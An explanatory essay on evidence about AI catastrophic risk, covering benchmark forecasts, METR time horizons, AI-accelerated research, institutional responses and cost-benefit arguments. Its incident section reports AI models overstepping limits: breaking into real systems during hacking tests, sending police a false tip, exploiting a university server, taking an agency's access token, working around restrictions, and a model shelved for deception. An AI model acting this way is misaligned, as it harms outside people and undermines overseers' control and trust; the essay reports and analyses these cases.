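| SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
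| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath were less impressive than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24 per cent during the survey. Still, the median forecaster predicted most of the benchmarks well.

That doesn't show that their fear of catastrophe is justified. Forecasters who expected all-capable machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Two people can also predict the same benchmark score and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards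 AGI.

The forecasters made some of their biggest errors on real-world outcomes rather than benchmark scores. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training make such weapons. Both errors make it harder to argue that better benchmark scores change little in practice, although revenue measures what customers will pay for, not danger.

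The testing organisation METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% success rate on it. Most of the tasks are software tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

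At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year. A 27-hour horizon would become 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027, and more than a working year by late 2028. If horizons instead went back to doubling a little less than twice a year, as they did from 2019 to 2025, the figure for late 2027 would be about 100 hours.

Even people close to these measurements find the trend hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the top figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though METR had changed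 the tasks in the meantime.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons with the early part of the trend, but it doesn't explain the best models' recent gains, because they passed 30 minutes long ago.

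### Whether success carries over to open-ended work

The bigger objection from sceptics such as Kapoor is that a program can check the answers to most of these tasks. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks, but developers can't easily use it when they need months to find out whether an answer was good, as with the choice of a research project. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

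METR has begun to test this. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR's Matt Putz expects that trends in it will remain hard to establish.

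Data from inside the companies also support the sceptics, at least on how capable AI is today. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In METR's tests, the best agent had a similar success rate on tasks that would take a person 27 hours. By this rough comparison, agents can do much longer tasks in benchmarks than in real research, by a factor of about nine.

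*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at an 80 per cent success rate and finds larger gaps. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed, and the gap had grown since June. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

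The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks is also less reassuring for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Of the five benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, forecasters underestimated progress most on the hacking test. An AI could therefore become dangerously good at hacking while still being poor at judging which research to pursue.

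The most important question for people who fear a sudden loss of control is whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

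The finding is more modest. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.6. The bottom of METR's range gives about 1.2. Outsiders also can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

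Measurements over the next year or two could narrow this disagreement. If agents' success at open-ended work inside AI companies rises as fast as their benchmark scores, the sceptics' objection will be much weaker. If time horizons pass several hundred hours and METR's staff still can't use the evaluations that models design, the sceptics will have been right that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended work.

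### Whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions

People worried about catastrophe predicted that AI systems would pursue their tasks in ways nobody wanted, and that this would get worse as the systems became more capable. Sceptics predicted ordinary faults that engineers could find and fix. Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026 as evidence.

Several of these happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by asking a model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations during such exercises, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had searched its records after OpenAI reported that its own models had accessed systems at Hugging Face.

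Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January. In all four, Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a site where programmers share code, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Gebru and Bender, writing in MIT Technology Review, likewise blame the summer's hacking incidents on poor security and object to talk of "rogue models".

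This explains much of what happened in those four cases, since the exercise was to attack a target. It is less convincing for a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to two alignment problems as well as to security: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

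On 9 October the company disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It considers them much less severe than the break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact". Some involved US government websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several of them in detail.

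In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

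In another case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used the script to copy its own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

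Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The police tip looks more like a gap in the instructions. The university server is harder to explain that way, because few people would need a rule against running commands on a stranger's computer.

The server case is also a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts, since access to the machine was useful for a task that had nothing to do with hacking. But the models in these accounts overstepped to finish a job. Anthropic doesn't describe any of them copying itself, evading shutdown or keeping what it had gained for a later purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants found a question about those abilities the most useful for reducing their disagreement, so the incidents don't settle that disagreement.

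How common such behaviour seems depends on which records one counts. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four it knew about, a rate of less than one in 100 million. In the UK tests, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21 per cent. Anthropic's rate is a poor guide to what models would do with the opportunity, because most transcripts gave a model little chance to attack anyone, and only 9.2 million, or 2 per cent, passed a first scan for signs of internet access. Anthropic may also have missed cases, because an earlier search had overlooked the January break-in and Claude itself did the second stage of the review. The UK rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers gave the model a hacking task, an internet connection and no cyber safeguards.

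OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a safeguard that worked. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned October release because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Sceptics can point out that testing found the problem and that OpenAI gave up a launch because of it. Worried readers can reply that a leading laboratory still trained a model that deceived people, despite strong reasons to avoid this. Both points are right, but this case doesn't show how many faults the tests missed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

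Anthropic has built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what those cases looked like, so the result doesn't show how the tools would handle a new one. Monitoring is also becoming harder, because models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning.

If the incidents were ordinary faults, unsanctioned actions should become rarer as companies fix their test environments and training, even in situations the fixes didn't anticipate. If greater capability makes models better at getting around restrictions and more persistent in trying, the rate should rise when testers give each new model the same exercise, with explicit instructions about where to stop. A falling rate would be only partly reassuring, because a model might recognise the exercise. The most alarming discovery would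 be a model that kept access it no longer needed for any task and hid the fact, because neither a missing instruction nor a misconfigured network would explain that.

### Whether institutions react in time

Carlsmith hoped that small disasters would prompt governments and companies to act before a large one, and the normal-technology thesis relies on AI spreading slowly enough to give them time. People who are more worried expect them to act too late.

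In October 2026, defenders had only days to respond to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws by auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026), fixes came out on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026), attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

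This is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Defenders used AI to find the flaws, shared the fixes and accepted some disruption while websites installed them. But an attacker with similar models could have found the same flaws and told nobody. Software is also unusually easy to defend, because once someone has written a fix, millions of people can copy it for free. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and willing patients, so success with PHP is weak evidence that the same approach would work against engineered viruses.

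Companies took much longer to notice what their own models had done. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August. It discovered the false police tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". If models' abilities double every few months, a company that needs seven months to find an incident may be running much more capable systems by then.

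The organisations changed their practices quickly once they knew about the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It also briefed the White House and later delayed training its next model. But the company found, described and graded most of these incidents itself. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed its openness and told TechCrunch that the disclosure "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

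Legislation has been slower. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. December 2027 is 16 months after the original deadline. If METR's trend continued for 16 months, time horizons would grow about 22-fold.

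Supporters of a delay can argue that rules don't protect anyone if nobody is ready to apply them, and the high-risk duties were never aimed mainly at AI escaping human control. The postponement is therefore better evidence of how slowly a large law takes effect than of how governments would respond to an impending catastrophe. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply in December 2026, about four months after the amendment came into force. Lawmakers can evidently act fast when harm is already visible and almost everyone condemns it. They would have no comparable reason to hurry if a catastrophe came without visible harm beforehand.

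The break-ins of 2026 were a visible but mild warning. Carlsmith's hope will look better founded if governments respond within a year or so with binding rules on how companies contain and monitor models during tests. It will look weaker if containment remains voluntary, companies still take months to notice incidents, and the EU postpones its duties again in 2027.

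## How large a risk must be to deserve concern

None of this evidence establishes how probable a catastrophe is, but people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. Someone who thinks their house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year and someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 50 will both buy a $20 smoke alarm, but only the second might consider paying a night watchman. Similarly, AI experts agreed for years on modest precautions, then disagreed when some of them called for much more demanding ones.

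### The agreement of 2015 and its end

Scott Alexander described that early agreement in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). Journalists had written that real AI researchers didn't share the fears of outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He answered by listing a dozen prominent researchers, living and dead, who had taken the danger or the prospect of superintelligence seriously. But he thought rival lists gave a false picture of two hostile camps.

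The sceptics and believers he read agreed that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, differing only in which point they stressed. LeCun, already the best-known sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press also presented as a sceptic, thought even a small chance was worth time and effort.

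Alexander chose these quotations himself, so they don't show what most researchers thought. He also saw a serious disagreement about urgency. Some people expected to deal with the problem when it came, while others feared that AI would improve too suddenly for that.

Experts no longer agree about bans. In 2015 LeCun cited Bengio's view that there was "quite a bit of time". Bengio has now signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, while LeCun opposes even a slowdown. Alexander wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement thought demands for a ban were idiotic, but Yudkowsky, one of those leaders, would now welcome an indefinite ban.

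Many of the worried researchers now expect powerful AI much sooner, which explains part of the change. The proposals also came to require much greater sacrifices. Hiring a few researchers costs almost nothing, so even a small risk justifies it. But a ban could put companies out of business and deprive patients of cures, so people will support one only if they think the risk is much larger.

### What a small risk of death is worth

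Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect to save one life, so economists put the *value of a statistical life* at $10 million. US agencies get similar figures, mainly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

If people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, then at the same rate, removing a 0.1 per cent risk is worth $10,000 to each person, and removing a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000. The calculation is less exact for large risks, because people who would pay $1,000 may not have $100,000. It counts only people's own lives, so somebody who cares nothing about distant generations can accept it.

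Ewa puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Finn puts it at 0.12 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a $10 billion research programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $20,000 per person by Ewa's estimate and $120 by Finn's. The programme would cost each American about $30, so both should support it. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk, Finn's figure would fall to $12, less than the cost, and he should oppose it, while Ewa should still support it.

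Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to US policy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

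They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Using a low value of $7 million per life and steeply discounting later benefits, they calculate that the package is worth $646 billion. About four fifths of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

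The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they call a low bar and find plausible but don't derive from data. The package would cost more than it is worth if the true figure were below about 0.06 percentage points. The AI measures account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so by the same arithmetic they would be worth the money even if they had only a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

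### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks what share of national income should go on making AI safer. The response to Covid-19 encouraged him to try to answer this. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. He admits that the comparison has many limits and that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

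The model assumes that people will develop AI in any case and that it brings a single risk of extinction after ten years. Until then, they divide their income between consumption and safety. Without any spending the risk is 1 per cent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. He then changes one assumption at a time:

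| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending is five times less effective | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

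These percentages look too high. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person, using Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. It would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 even if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but count ten years of safety spending as one year's cost. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and 15.8 per cent is the best amount for a risk of 10 per cent.

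The corrected result depends heavily on how much the first few billion dollars achieve, so it doesn't show that safety research is a waste of money. In Jones's baseline, the first $10 billion has only about a 1-in-800,000 chance of preventing extinction, well short of the 1 in 65,000 needed to justify the AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package. But Jones assumes that progress depends only on the share of GDP spent. If a small field has problems that cost little to solve and that nobody has yet tackled, the first $10 billion could achieve far more than his formula allows. Neither paper measures how much risk a given amount of safety work removes.

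### Pascal's mugging

A common complaint about such arguments is that they would let anyone demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The wallet is worth one happy day to him and the offer is worth 100 on average, so he hands over the wallet. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting tiny chances of enormous gains dominate a decision. Yudkowsky, who coined the name "Pascal's mugging", is also one of the people most worried about AI.

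Most published estimates of AI risk are far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. The median answer to AI Impacts' main extinction question was 5 per cent, and people insure their homes against much less likely events. The cost-benefit case also limits the stakes to one life per person, so it justifies little spending when the probability is tiny. For example, the members of the public who put the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million should be willing to pay about 33 cents each to remove the risk.

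The complaint has more force against measures that have only a tiny chance of making a difference, however large the overall risk. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* responds by comparing the case for working on such risks to the case for voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think voters are being tricked.

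Preventing a catastrophe still differs from ordinary safety policy in how certain the benefit is. A road law that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly save lives, about 3,300 of them. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount saves as many Americans on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. People who want to be confident that their money does some good can reasonably prefer the road law. Others may prefer the programme because extinction is permanent, whereas a country can recover from 3,300 deaths.

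### Multiplying numbers nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that putting numbers on speculation makes it look like measurement. They write that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor have a point, because anyone could invent a 0.1 per cent chance of an invasion and value removing it at $10,000 per person.

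But ignoring AI risk because the estimates are poor also amounts to a forecast. One way to avoid relying on a precise estimate is to work out how high the risk must be to justify a policy. If the $30 research programme would remove a hundredth of the risk, it is worth the money at any risk above 0.03 per cent. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament both put the risk higher than that, so both groups could support the programme. But a policy that is worthwhile only above 1 per cent would divide them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would then apply fully, because the decision would depend on a number that nobody can check.

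Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require probabilities. One well-known method is to ask how much people would regret each choice if it proved wrong. If they fund research and AI proves harmless, they will have wasted $30 each, but if they don't fund it and AI proves deadly, they will have lost the chance to prevent the harm. The method therefore favours funding the research as long as it might work. People could bitterly regret either imposing a ban or rejecting one, so the method doesn't settle that harder question either.

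### Thorstad's challenge

Some philosophers who worry about extinction go well beyond the cost-benefit case. These *longtermists* want above all to make humanity's distant future go well. In 2013 Bostrom argued that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on this sort of argument, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would never accept.

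David Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the claim is also greatly exaggerated. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, this century and everything after it are worth *v*/*r* on average. Removing a share *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

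(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove now, but if it persists, humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and these two effects cancel out. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, a high risk makes safety work less valuable, because humanity is less likely to reach them.

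Longtermists can escape this result if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk becomes very low. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the danger passes:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
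|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

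Thorstad finds no good reason to expect the danger to end soon. He doubts that humanity will become wise enough, and settling other planets would offer little protection from engineered diseases or hostile AI. But he leaves aside the argument that many people worried about AI find most convincing, which is that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a benign superintelligence could do so. *x risk agnosticism* adds that people should divide their confidence among several models of the future. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table would value the reduction at 16 centuries or more. However, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities like this 10 per cent when they are picked without evidence.

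Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also examines Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom treats it as a chance that humanity survives the whole billion years in which those 10¹⁶ people would live. To have even that small a chance, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Longtermists often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, so this seemingly tiny change would require cutting the risk about 100,000-fold and keeping it that low for ten million centuries.

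Thorstad acknowledges that these arguments hardly affect the cost-benefit case for people alive today. For them, a higher risk does make safety work more valuable. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk of death is worth $200,000 to each person, ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2 per cent risk.

### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. To save lives on balance, the delay would have to lower the chance of everybody dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. Ewa, who puts that chance at 20 per cent, should accept the delay if it would remove more than a fiftieth of the risk. Finn, who puts it at 0.12 per cent, should refuse the delay even if it would remove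 the risk entirely.

The assumption that AI would immediately halve the world's deaths is generous, because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Many of the people saved would be old, with fewer years left to live than the young people extinction would kill. Both points make delay easier to justify. But a delay in one country may lower the risk very little if developers elsewhere continue.

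In a 2024 model where AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone, Jones similarly found that people could rationally accept fairly large risks if AI also helped them live longer. *The AI Dilemma* extends that model with the options of pausing for safety work and of growing richer without advanced AI. The second option weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who would prosper anyway gain less from taking it.

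### Concern without a remedy

A risk can deserve great concern and still justify little spending. Removing a 5 per cent risk of death would be worth $500,000 to each person, but a programme that doesn't reduce that risk is worth nothing. A 0.01 per cent risk is far less alarming, but removing it would be worth $1,000 to each person, so a $100 device that eliminated it would be worth buying for everyone.

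Spending money to reduce a danger can even make it worse. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of research into deflecting asteroids. Some of the people most worried about human extinction oppose this research, because the same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth.

Safety research can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and the research has a 10 per cent chance of removing a tenth of that risk and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. On average it would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $1,000 per person. That would justify spending $30 per person on the research, but not $10,000.

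## Why people who build AI continue despite their own fears

Removing a 10 per cent risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, at the value US agencies put on a life. Some people who put the risk from AI that high still work on building it. They publicly explained why in the autumn of 2026, after a colleague resigned.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down for the press. Constantin reports that the post passed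 150 million views within about two days.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects replies from people at the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Anna Wang, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic backed the warning, as did Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

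These replies don't quite confirm what Coxon said. He spoke of the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was. People who disagreed with Coxon also had less reason to reply. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, but it warns of AI outrunning human control and doesn't mention extinction. The fear is real and reaches senior staff, but nobody knows what share of employees hold it.

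People outside the AI companies share these fears. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey. Over half of its 1,580 respondents, most of them academics, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", and others repeated the charge that such talk is marketing. Zeteo's journalists took the warning seriously but criticized the people who agreed with it, asking why they had waited so long and whether producing a plan for alignment wasn't Hubinger's own job.

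Four days after the resignation, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the whole industry to slow down. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026), but none of them stopped work.

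### Reasons for staying

Coxon's example became a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want worried employees to resign, worried companies to stop, and both to explain why publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and insiders and their defenders offer several reasons.

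One argument for staying is that somebody else would do the work. If Anthropic can replace an engineer within a month, resigning delays the work very little, but staying also achieves very little unless the replacement would care less about safety. That is plausible for someone in Hubinger's job and less so for someone who makes pretraining more efficient. The argument also fails for large groups. The signatories of the July statement include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind, and no company could quickly replace hundreds of such people if they left together.

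Amodei makes a similar argument about whole companies. He thinks that if Anthropic didn't build powerful AI, authoritarian states or less careful firms might build it first, so he wants careful developers at or near the front. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safe practice is possible and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

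There is some evidence for this. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators have since begun, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But rivals will copy a practice more readily if it doesn't make them fall behind. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both.

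Whether joining the race makes a good outcome more likely depends on how much it speeds everyone up, which nobody has measured. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic with an example in which things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and 60 per cent of the time if a rival does. Suppose that joining the race gives Anthropic an even chance of winning it. The overall chance of a good outcome then rises from 60 to 70 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both figures by 15 points, the overall chance falls to 55 per cent and Anthropic should have stayed out.

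Some defenders of the careful companies go further and want them to widen their lead now so that they can use it for safety later. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI firm Mechanize, argues that only a company with a lead can take precautions that slow it down, because trailing firms would catch up with a leader that paused today. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks there is time.

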